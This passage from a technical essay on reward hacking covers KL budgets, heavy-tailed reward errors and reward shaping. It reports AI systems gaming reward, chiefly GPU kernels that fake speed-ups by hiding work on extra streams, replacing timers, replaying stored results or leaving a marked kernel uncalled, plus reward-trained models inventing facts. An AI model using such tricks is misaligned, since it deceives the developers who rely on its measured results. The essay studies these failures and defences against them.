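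For ten versions of the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The lines in √M and M also fitted much worse at the other proxy sizes. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker, because a line in log M explained 99.0%. Over this range, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 and is almost straight when plotted against log M. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies. When random errors changed a third of the labels, √(log M) fitted slightly worse than before, and log M did marginally better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy.

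They got similar results when they reweighted the sampled answers by e raised to a multiple of the proxy reward, which imitates ideal training under a KL penalty. They did not train a language model against the proxies. For the four prompts they examined, the gold scores were also not quite normally distributed, with low scores more spread out than high ones.

In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase. For best-of-n, where the KL is close to log n − 1, the number of candidates can therefore grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. This rule gives the rate at which to raise the budget but not its starting value, since p is unknown. The fits also test the height of the peak rather than the KL at which it occurs.

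In the theory, exceeding the budget is wasteful but harmless. The proxy in the proof equals the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so the two rewards have the same average however hard the policy optimises the proxy. A trained reward model has no such guarantee, and a falling gold reward shows that the model's high scores no longer match the expected gold reward.

An earlier stopping rule, from *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), uses the curve of score against effort directly. It stops training once the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour drops below a threshold. To set the threshold, the designer has to supply a limit on how much the proxy and true rewards can differ. In the paper's experiments, on small artificial tasks such as grid worlds, the true reward rose and then fell 19.3% of the time. The rule prevented every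 such fall but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the task.

### Raising the score and inflating it

The KL cost derived above is the cost of raising the score, whether or not the answers improve. To find the cost of inflation, we split the score into quality and error. We assume the two are independent and normal under the reference policy, with variances of 0.75 and 0.25, so the score has a variance of 1. The way to raise the score with the least KL divergence is to multiply each answer's probability by e^(λ × quality) and by e^(λ × error). This raises average quality by 0.75λ and average error by 0.25λ.

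A quarter of the gain is therefore false, whether the gain is 1σ at 0.5 nats or 4σ at 8 nats. Quality and error both have quadratic costs, so the false share stays constant, as in the earlier table of cost curves. A KL penalty limits the false score in this case, but it limits real improvement in the same proportion.

Under these assumptions the gold reward could never fall as the proxy reward rose. It did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they conclude that some errors must be of another kind. They mainly attribute these errors to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

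Which answers the proxy misjudges matters as much as the average size of its errors. Calculations in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) show that a proxy that misjudges only the highest-scoring answers can look acceptable at a small KL, but performance collapses as the KL grows. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example with a few possible answers, in which the proxy overrates some rare, bad ones. As a flexible method optimises the proxy harder, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. A more restricted method, which cannot concentrate on the worst of these answers, ends at 0.60 with the same proxy. If the proxy's largest error is instead on an answer that is already common, even the restricted method can reduce the true reward to 0.04.

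The best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much effort inflation takes when the gold reward does fall. They could not fit the proxy reward well, but suppose its gain is d and the gain in gold reward is d(0.8 − 0.2d), with the constants chosen for illustration.

| KL, in nats | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in gold reward | False part | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
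| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 9 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 80% |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

Between 1 and 16 nats of optimisation, the effort needed for a further unit of proxy reward quadruples, from 2 nats to 8. The effort needed for a further unit of false score rises by only a third, from 3.3 nats to 4.4, and can never exceed 5. Optimising beyond 4 nats produces no further real improvement. Up to that point, effort is a convex function of proxy reward, false score and real improvement, but the effort needed for a further unit rises fastest for real improvement, so the convexity limits real improvement more than it limits false score.

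Mroueh derives a bound on the gold reward with a similar shape, a term proportional to the square root of KL minus a term proportional to KL. Mroueh assumes that the proxy overrates answers more as the policy moves away from the reference policy, but does not explain why reward models make this error.

### Estimating the false part

With a gold model, a designer can estimate inflation directly. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts the proxy and gold rewards on a common scale by giving both a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the same set of answers. After optimisation, it divides the gain in gold reward by the gain in proxy reward and subtracts the result from 1. This gives the inflated share of the proxy gain, which is 0 if the gold reward rose as much as the proxy reward, 1 if it did not change, and more than 1 if it fell.

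They applied this to language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, between 41% and 66% of the gain was false, depending on the language model and the proxy. In one run, the false share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end, whereas it would have stayed constant if the errors had been independent and normal. The gold reward levelled off and hardly fell, which they attribute to the penalty.

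Proxies trained on more comparisons were harder to inflate. With best-of-64, the false share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

The false gains depended on each proxy's particular errors. Neither proxy used in reinforcement learning could check facts, but one gave higher scores to confident details. Models trained on it invented information in response to at least 97% of questions about things that don't exist. Models trained on the other proxy learned to avoid answering, and left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

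A gold model can also help raise the gaming cost during training. Wang and colleagues audited randomly chosen answers, replacing the proxy reward with the gold reward and subtracting a penalty proportional to the inflation above a set tolerance. They held the product of the audit rate and the penalty size constant. With 2% of answers audited, judge models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 67.2% of the time, hardly more than the 66.6% without audits. With 20% audited and a penalty one-tenth the size, the figure was 71.4%. Rare, large penalties halved the false share of the gain but made training erratic, because a few penalised answers dominated each update.

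They also tried targeted audits, which checked an answer whenever the proxy scored it well above a second proxy. The answers bunched slightly just below the threshold, as the New York exam papers did just above the pass mark, though the difference from random audits could be due to chance.

The estimated false share of a gain depends on how quality and score are scaled. In the example with independent errors, a quarter of the gain is false when quality and score are in the same units. If each is instead rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, as in the method of Wang and colleagues, only 13% of the same gain counts as false. Comparisons between proxies or over time are more informative than any single figure.

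The gold reward is also the output of a model. In the riddle about holes and water, the answer with the highest proxy score among 30,000 draws was about potholes. The gold model scored it 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models, which agreed on 91% of pairs of answers. Judge models from another family agreed with the average on only 85% to 86%.

If the proxy and the gold model share a flaw, the method cannot detect it and counts the gain from exploiting it as real. An ensemble has the same problem when its members share a flaw. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments also leave out any difference between the gold model's preferences and what people want.

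## Scores without a ceiling: heavy-tailed errors and false speed-ups in GPU code

If scores follow a normal distribution, doubling the gain in the average score takes at least four times the KL divergence. This limit depends on extreme scores being very rare. If a score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, a policy can raise its average score by any amount with almost no KL divergence.

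Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this and look for heavy tails in two reward models. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every positive a, the chance of a score above t, multiplied by e^(at), grows without limit as t grows. This condition holds when the chance falls like 1/t², but not for the normal and exponential distributions, which are therefore light-tailed.

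### How the cost vanishes

By the first theorem, any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite average can be changed to reach any higher target average while keeping the KL divergence from the original below any positive limit. Kwa and colleagues do this by choosing a high threshold t and raising the chance of exceeding it to c/t, where c is the gain they want in the average. Scores above t average more than t, so the overall average rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is at most about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the chance rose. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

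Suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t ≥ 1. The average score is then 2, and scores above t average 2t.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, before | Chance after | Rise in average score | KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.6 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 2.0 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 2.0 | 0.00001 |
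| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 0.0017 |

In the third row, the average score doubles although 999 answers in 1,000 are as ordinary as before. The gain of 200 in the last row has a lower gaming cost than this gain of 2. If the extreme scores are errors, the true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, in which the proxy reward can be arbitrarily high while the true reward is no better than the reference policy's.

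The lower bound on KL derived earlier, λm − log E[e^(λX)], does not limit gaming here because the average of e^(λX) is infinite for every positive λ. The minimum KL is zero for every gain, and a flat line at zero is still convex, so a designer also has to check that the curve rises.

The second theorem covers light tails, where a limit on KL again limits the score. Rearranging the same bound shows that a policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most (K + log E[e^(λX)])/λ, which is finite for some positive λ when the tail is light. The largest possible gain shrinks to zero as K does. Kwa and colleagues prove the theorem with the same exponential reweighting of answers used to derive the bound.

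The exponential distribution lies on the boundary between light and heavy tails. If scores follow one with an average of 1, raising the average by m requires a KL divergence of at least m − log(1 + m) nats. A gain of 2 requires 0.90 nats, about 150 times as much as in the third row of the table. The divergence required for each extra unit of gain rises towards 1 nat, so the total grows almost linearly for large gains. With any tail heavier than exponential, a gain of any size is possible with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

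Extreme answers can be hard to find even when the KL divergence is small. In the example, a model would need about a million draws to produce one score above 1,000, and ordinary reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an answer that the model never tries. The number of draws needed to reach a score of t grows with t², so the gaming cost measured in draws is convex. But the model has to find the answer only once before training can make it more common, so the search is closer to a fixed cost.

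### When quality keeps rising

The fourth theorem gives conditions under which optimisation works despite errors. It assumes that the score is quality plus error, that the two are independent and light-tailed, and that quality has no upper limit. The average quality under the best policy then grows without limit as developers weaken the KL penalty.

In the proof, as in the earlier example with independent normal errors, the best policy multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(λ × quality) and by e^(λ × error). Because quality and error are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of quality, which shifts upwards just as it would if the score had no errors, even though the error rises too.

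Independence is a strong assumption, but assuming only that errors have light tails and average zero is not enough to replace it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. Scores have normal errors with a variance of 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The highest scores then come almost entirely from answers in that middle range, so raising the score cannot raise quality without limit.

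The first theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed KL penalty, the score and the divergence are more likely to both grow, possibly along with quality. They are more worried about developers who adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a target. A model can then raise its average score by making its rare false scores more extreme. Once those scores make up most of the average, the model loses little reward by giving up quality to make room for them.

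### Selecting the highest scores

Best-of-n sampling, hiring and funding all select from the top of a ranking. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how stricter selection affects quality. The score is again the sum of quality and an independent error. They call Goodhart's law weak if further selection doesn't improve quality and strong if it lowers quality.

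| Quality | Error | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Average quality rises, then stays level |
| Normal | Normal | Average quality keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Average quality rises, then falls back to its level without selection |
| Power law | Power law | The heavier tail decides |

In the third row, the harm arises because a lower-quality candidate needs a larger error to pass the bar, and with power-law errors, the larger the required error, the further a typical passing error exceeds it. If the density of the error falls like 1/x⁴ and the bar is 10, passing candidates of quality 0 have an average score of 15, while those of quality 1 average 14.5. Among passing candidates, a higher score is therefore a sign of lower quality.

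El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the score and quality have a correlation of 0.9 across all candidates, selecting fewer than the top 49% can be counter-productive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, their formula gives a limit of about one candidate in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99. So a designer can't tell from the correlation alone how hard it is safe to optimise.

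The assumption of independence matters here as well. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it and distinguish four outcomes as the score required for selection rises:

- No Goodhart effect: the score stays correlated with quality, which approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation fades to zero, but quality still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: average quality stays below some level short of the maximum.
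- Strong: average quality falls to its minimum.

If quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error, the outcome is benign whatever the correlation between them. But Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which larger errors tend to come with lower quality, and a lighter tail makes the outcome worse. The density of the error falls like 1/xᵇ, and average quality among scores above m falls roughly like 1/mᵇ⁻¹. At m = 10, that average is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for the lighter tail, b = 5. To judge a reward, a designer therefore needs to know what kind of answer gets the extreme scores as well as how heavy the tail is.

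### Looking for heavy tails in reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat.

They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a standard test for power-law tails. The estimator divides the largest values in a sample by a cut-off just below them and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the chance of exceeding t falls like 1/tᵃ, this average should stay near 1/a as the cut-off moves.

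Starling's scores for the Llama texts were close to normally distributed, and the Hill estimate did not stabilize. Pythia's scores for random tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. One outlier could indicate a heavy tail, and the Hill estimate was steady at about 0.20 for the higher scores but not for the lower ones. Kwa and colleagues judged these scores consistent with a light tail. They gave more weight to the Llama texts because a language model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

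Random samples contain few extreme scores, so the researchers also used an optimisation method to search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored only about 2.2, and Llama would produce it with probability around e^(−1,340). A policy that used it for 1% of its answers would diverge from Llama by about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Best-of-n could draw more than a million answers at the same divergence.

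This is good evidence that ordinary scores from these two models are not heavy-tailed, but weaker evidence about rare flaws. In the worked example, a flaw affecting one answer in a million was enough to double the average score, and a sample of 30,000 would probably contain no example of such a flaw. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also don't guarantee light-tailed errors, since large errors could cancel large differences in quality, though the researchers consider this unlikely.

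Kwa and colleagues think the gold reward probably fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because error and quality were not independent, but they don't rule out heavier tails in those reward models. In 2025, Majka and El-Mhamdi still listed measuring the tails of scores in real applications as future work.

### Speed as a reward

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the computation in modern AI, using small programs called kernels. Writing fast kernels takes rare skill, so several groups have used language models to write them. A common test is KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks with reference solutions written in the PyTorch library. A kernel's score is its speed-up, the reference solution's running time divided by the kernel's. As the kernel's measured time approaches zero, the score grows without limit.

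In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for GPUs. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported speed-ups of at least 50 times on some operations, but a median of 1.34 times over all 250 tasks. According to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the check for correct results. Within days, the company confirmed the fault and apologised (statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

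Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published a revised paper in September, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran an updated system on 200 of the tasks and found an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with exploitable faults. They also describe kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

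In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning with the speed-up as its reward. In 82 of the 250 tasks, the model's code started extra CUDA streams, which are separate queues of work on the GPU. The timer did not wait for these queues, which produced a false speed-up of about 18 times. The paper's abstract now gives corrected figures, but later tables still give much higher ones that appear to predate the correction.

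| CUDA-L1 speed-up over 250 tasks | Apparently before correction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.7 | 3.12 |
| Median | 1.81 | 1.42 |
| Maximum | 449 | 120 |

The correction lowered the mean by 82% and the median by 22%. As with price benchmarks, the median is harder to distort when moving a few readings a long way is no harder than moving them slightly. Reporting the median does not help during training, though, because the model earns its reward from individual kernels.

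### Why a false 100 costs no more than a false 2

Suppose a kernel is written so that the timer misses a share h of its work. Its reported speed-up is 1/(1 − h), which is 2 if half of the work is hidden, 10 if 90% is and 100 if 99% is. Even if the effort were proportional to the share hidden, with k the effort of hiding all of the work, a false speed-up of s would take effort k(1 − 1/s). This gaming cost is concave and never exceeds k. Going from 1 to 2 takes 0.5k, while going from 10 to 100 takes only 0.09k.

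In practice the effort is probably closer to a fixed amount. Once a model has learned to start an extra stream, it can move the whole computation there as easily as part of it. The size of the false gain then depends mostly on how long the reference solution takes. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes another trick of this kind, in which a kernel does nothing and the checker treats the reference solution's output, which is still in memory, as the kernel's.

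The same update lengthened many tasks, because starting a kernel could take up much of the measured time in very short ones. For example, it raised the running time of ReLU, a simple operation, from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Longer tasks make comparisons between kernels that do the work more accurate, but they also increase the reward for skipping it. If starting an empty kernel takes 0.01 milliseconds, skipping the work would have given a speed-up of 1.3 on the old ReLU task and gives about 700 on the new one, though the larger speed-up is easier to notice.

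Such tricks were still common in 2026. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that automated checks rejected 589 kernels, or 14.5% of all submissions by AI agents. The most common fault, in 259 kernels, was computing at a lower numerical precision than the task required. Another 134 kernels replaced the timing functions, 100 hid work on other streams and 67 stored correct results during the correctness check to replay them during timing. These faults probably differ greatly in how quickly it gets harder to inflate the score further. Lower precision speeds up a kernel only as much as the hardware allows, whereas a kernel that controls the timer can report any time.

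### Limiting the reported gain

A designer can make the reward less sensitive to extreme speed-ups. Li and colleagues rescale the rewards and clip the result at 1.5, so that no single kernel dominates an update. Their training algorithm compares kernels in groups, subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If four kernels in a group of eight have a speed-up of 1 and four have 1.5, the two sets are 2 standard deviations apart. If one of the faster kernels instead has a false speed-up of 100, the genuine speed-ups of 1 and 1.5 are only 0.015 standard deviations apart. Clipping the false score after this division reduces its influence but doesn't restore the difference between the others.

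Taking the logarithm of the speed-up before rescaling would keep the honest kernels 0.27 standard deviations apart in this example. It also turns a power-law tail into an exponential one. If the speed-up exceeds t with probability 1/t², raising its average logarithm by 1 takes at least 0.9 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average speed-up by any amount takes almost none.

Some very large speed-ups are real, however. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix by a full one, and the reference solution performs a full matrix multiplication, even though most of the diagonal matrix's entries are zero. CUDA-L1 instead multiplied each row by a single number, which was 64 times faster. A low cap would give the model little extra reward for finding such shortcuts. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about a stock-trading agent, which would ignore very large gains and losses if its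 reward were clipped.

The hardware sets a less arbitrary ceiling. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates this limit for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so it needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can overlap with the calculation. Any kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds must therefore be faulty. If the reference solution took 0.2 milliseconds, no real speed-up could exceed 1.45.

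Such a limit removes the tail of false scores without penalising real improvements, provided the designer counts only the operations the task needs. A limit based on the full multiplication would wrongly reject the shortcut for diagonal matrices. False gains below the limit still pass. The lab adds that its estimate is generous to the kernel, so even a result close to the limit deserves checking.

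### Audits that grow with the claim

With no ceiling on the score, a fixed audit rate cannot prevent gaming if the only penalty is losing the reward. Suppose a kernel's real speed-up is 1.5, the reward equals the reported speed-up, and an audit that finds a false claim sets the reward to zero. If developers audit 90% of kernels, adding a false gain of more than 13.5 raises the expected reward. At 99%, the false gain has to exceed 148.5, but a kernel that controls the timer can produce a gain that large just as easily.

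Suppose the chance of an audit is (m/10)², where m is the false gain, until it reaches certainty at m = 10. The expected reward is then highest at a false gain of 5.3, and any false gain of 10 or more earns nothing. If a failed audit also carries a penalty of 100, the best false gain falls to about 0.5. The audits make the cost of gaming convex, even though the trick itself is no harder to use for a large gain than for a small one.

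*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) analyses audits of this kind for a forecaster who reports the probability of an event. The chance of failing an audit rises with the distance between the reported probability r and the true probability p, for example as (q/2)(r − p)². If failure costs c, the expected cost is (qc/2)(r − p)², which is convex.

Chan considers forecasts that influence the event they predict, as when a prediction of high inflation leads people to spend sooner. Strictly proper scoring rules reward honesty when a forecast has no such influence, but here they give the forecaster a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, the event's probability moves halfway towards the forecast, and the penalty is a weight times the square of the exaggeration (q = 2). Under a quadratic scoring rule, the best forecast is 0.80 if the weight is 1 and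 0.71 if it is 10. No finite weight brings it down to 0.7, because the marginal cost of exaggerating starts at zero.

A fixed payment solves this problem in Chan's model, because the forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating and reports the truth to avoid the penalty. But the model assumes that the forecaster already knows the true probability, so it leaves out the effort of finding it. A fixed reward for any kernel that passes the audit would give no incentive to write a fast one.

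The auditor may also lack the knowledge that the audit requires. Chan points out that making the chance of detection depend on the distance from the truth requires some knowledge of the truth, and that an inaccurate forecast can look as plausible as an accurate one. Developers who score kernels see the claimed speed-up but not how much of it is false. They can use the size of the claim instead, since real speed-ups of 50 times are rare and a genuine one will pass the check.

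Li and colleagues do this in training. When a speed-up exceeds 3, or is more than twice the previous best, they run the kernel again on another GPU of the same type and accept the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. This catches random timing errors, but a kernel that hides its work on another stream would get the same false result on both GPUs, so they also have a second model check the code when the reward jumps.

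*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) also concentrates its checks on the fastest kernels. For each of 59 problems, reviewers started with the fastest supposedly correct kernel in Sakana AI's archive, rejected it if it gamed the test or only called PyTorch, and moved on to the next fastest until one passed. Because the review came after the kernels were written, it removed false speed-ups from the results but did not change the system's incentives. *Kevin* (2025) instead applies its checks during training and gives no reward to kernels that fail them.

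Such rules catch only the tricks their designers have thought of. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes an earlier system that gave no reward to code without the marker that identifies a custom kernel. The model learned to include a marked kernel and never call it. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) reports a kernel with a claimed speed-up of 104.89× that was reading meaningless data. Although a claim that large is reason for an audit, the kernel passed the company's checks until its engineers added a test that the same input always gives the same output.

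## Rewards that flatten out: clipping, log-sigmoid and sigmoid shaping

Clipping a speed-up limits the reward from a single false measurement. Researchers clipped rewards when they trained the first deep-learning agents on video games, but they did so to keep learning stable rather than to prevent reward gaming.

Some Atari games award far more points than others. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest possible score is 10 in Surround and 89 million in Video Pinball. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes an algorithm that learned seven games with the same settings. To handle the different scales, the researchers changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, then tested the agents on the real scores. This limited the size of the errors the network learned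 from, which made it easier to use one learning rate for all the games, but the researchers acknowledged that the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 in a 2015 paper, and *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes that a reward of 1,000 then has the same effect on the agent as a reward of 1.

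*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) tested an agent without reward clipping. This agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of 57 games, with a median improvement of 0.4% and a mean improvement of 34%. It did worse on some games because the full rewards changed what it had to learn. In one game, the clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved.

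Atari clipping limits the reward at each step, so an agent can still earn an unlimited total by collecting many small rewards. A language model usually gets one score for a whole answer, so a ceiling on that score also limits the total.

### What each transformation pays

Let r be the reward model's score for an answer, and r_ref its score for a reference answer to the same prompt, usually written by the starting model. The centred score is r − r_ref. μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores during training, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

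- A hard ceiling pays min(r, B), where B is fixed.
- A running clip pays r if it lies between μ − s and μ + s, and otherwise pays the nearer end of that range.
- Mean-std scaling pays (r − μ)/s.
- Min-max scaling pays (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min), using the lowest and highest scores so far.
- The log-sigmoid pays log sigmoid(r − r_ref).
- Preference as Reward pays sigmoid(r − r_ref), averaged over one or more reference answers.

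The table shows the reward an answer receives when r_ref is 0. The hard ceiling is 3, the running clip uses a standard deviation of 1, and min-max scaling uses a range of −10 to 10. Mean-std scaling uses a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Transformation | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 6 | Gain from 6 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Hard ceiling | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
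| Running clip, mean 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Running clip, mean 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Mean-std | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Min-max | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.693 | −0.313 | −0.049 | −0.002 | 0.002 |
| Sigmoid | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Under the sigmoid, the first unit of score inflation adds 0.231 to the reward and the seventh adds about 1/150 as much, so each further equal gain in reward takes more effort to game, even if every unit of score takes the same effort to inflate. Mean-std and min-max scaling change how much reward a unit of inflation adds, but every unit within a given range adds the same amount.

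The log-sigmoid and the sigmoid behave almost identically for high scores but differ for low ones. Raising an answer's score from −6 to −5 adds 0.996 to the reward under the log-sigmoid and 0.004 under the sigmoid. The log-sigmoid has a ceiling of zero but no floor, so it gives the largest reward increases for improving the worst answers.

### Where the log-sigmoid comes from

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive the log-sigmoid from the goal of training. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference answer, and they want the trained model to answer as the starting model would if it gave only good answers. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each answer's original probability by the chance that it is good. Training with a KL penalty of weight 1 multiplies each probability by e raised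 to the reward, so the reward should be the logarithm of that chance. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance is sigmoid(r − r_ref), which makes the reward the log-sigmoid of r − r_ref.

Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of producing the second answer rather than the first by about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid of the scores multiplies them by 1.01. A reward model probably can't reliably distinguish the two answers, so the factor of 10 would mostly amplify noise.

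They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and, separately, to be harmless. The reference for helpfulness was the score that 15% of the starting model's answers would exceed, and the reference for harmlessness was the score of a stock refusal. At every KL divergence they tested, judge models preferred answers from models trained on the log-sigmoid to answers from models trained on the raw score. Models trained on the raw score overused lists and advice to consult a professional, and the log-sigmoid substantially reduced both.

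Neither part of the transformation helped by itself. Subtracting the reference score changes every reward for a prompt by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. The log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than the raw score because, as with ensembles, scores from preference-trained reward models have no fixed zero point. If ordinary answers to a prompt score about 5, raising one answer's score by 1 adds 0.004 to its log-sigmoid reward, compared with 0.38 if they score about 0.

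### A test of the shapes

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025, last revised November 2026), Fu, Zhao and colleagues compared these transformations in reinforcement learning. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. During training, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the new model's answers with those of the starting model.

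The table shows results on two benchmarks after one pass through the training data. The win rate is against the starting model and corrects for answer length. MT-Bench scores conversations from 0 to 10.

| Reward | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Running clip | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Mean-std | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
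| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid (Preference as Reward) | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The unshaped reward produced obvious failures. When asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, one model praised Caribbean beaches at length and didn't compare the prices. Another model, when asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, strung technical words together into nonsense.

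They also tested three methods that change the reward model itself. The best, which averages the weights of several reward models, reached 60.7%, and the other two ended at zero.

These differences were measured at the end of training. When Fu and colleagues instead took the checkpoint with the highest win rate on their test prompts, the unshaped reward reached 70.5% on the same benchmark, the running clip 70.6% and the log-sigmoid 72.2%. The sigmoid therefore made the stopping point matter less, which is useful when nobody can check quality often enough to find the best checkpoint. It did not lead to a better model than careful early stopping would have.

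The models trained on unshaped, mean-std, clipped and log-sigmoid rewards began to deteriorate when the raw score reached about 6. The sigmoid and min-max runs did not exceed that score in the first pass. In a second pass, the min-max and averaged reward model runs declined, while the sigmoid run kept its win rate.

The sigmoid's output can also be used to predict how often a judge would prefer the answer to the reference. Fu and colleagues found that this prediction tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that. The output reaches 0.8 at a centred score of about 1.4, where the sigmoid's slope is still 64% of its slope at zero. The reward therefore keeps pushing scores up for some distance after they become unreliable.

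### Why clipping failed and centring mattered

The running clip has a ceiling, but it rises with the mean of the model's scores. As the two clip rows in the first table show, raising a score from 6 to 7 adds no reward when the mean is 0, but adds a full unit once the mean reaches 6. Inflating an ordinary answer's score further can therefore always increase its reward, which is probably why the running clip did no better than the unshaped reward. Min-max scaling has the opposite effect, because each new record score widens the range and lowers the reward per unit of score.

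An upper bound on the reward isn't enough to prevent gaming either. Fu and colleagues tried a bounded function of the centred score that rises slowly at first and faster as the score increases. Early in training, the win rate was lower than with the sigmoid, and later the model gamed the reward. This function added the most reward for the score increases to which the sigmoid adds the least, so the result is the most direct evidence in their paper that the shape of a bounded reward matters.

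The exact formula mattered less than centring. Steeper sigmoids, the hyperbolic tangent and a fitted polynomial all gave similar results on centred scores, and worse results on uncentred ones. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten. With an uncentred sigmoid, raising an answer's score one unit above the ordinary level adds 0.004 to the reward if ordinary answers to the prompt score 5, and 0.011 if they score −5. With centring, it adds 0.231 in both cases.

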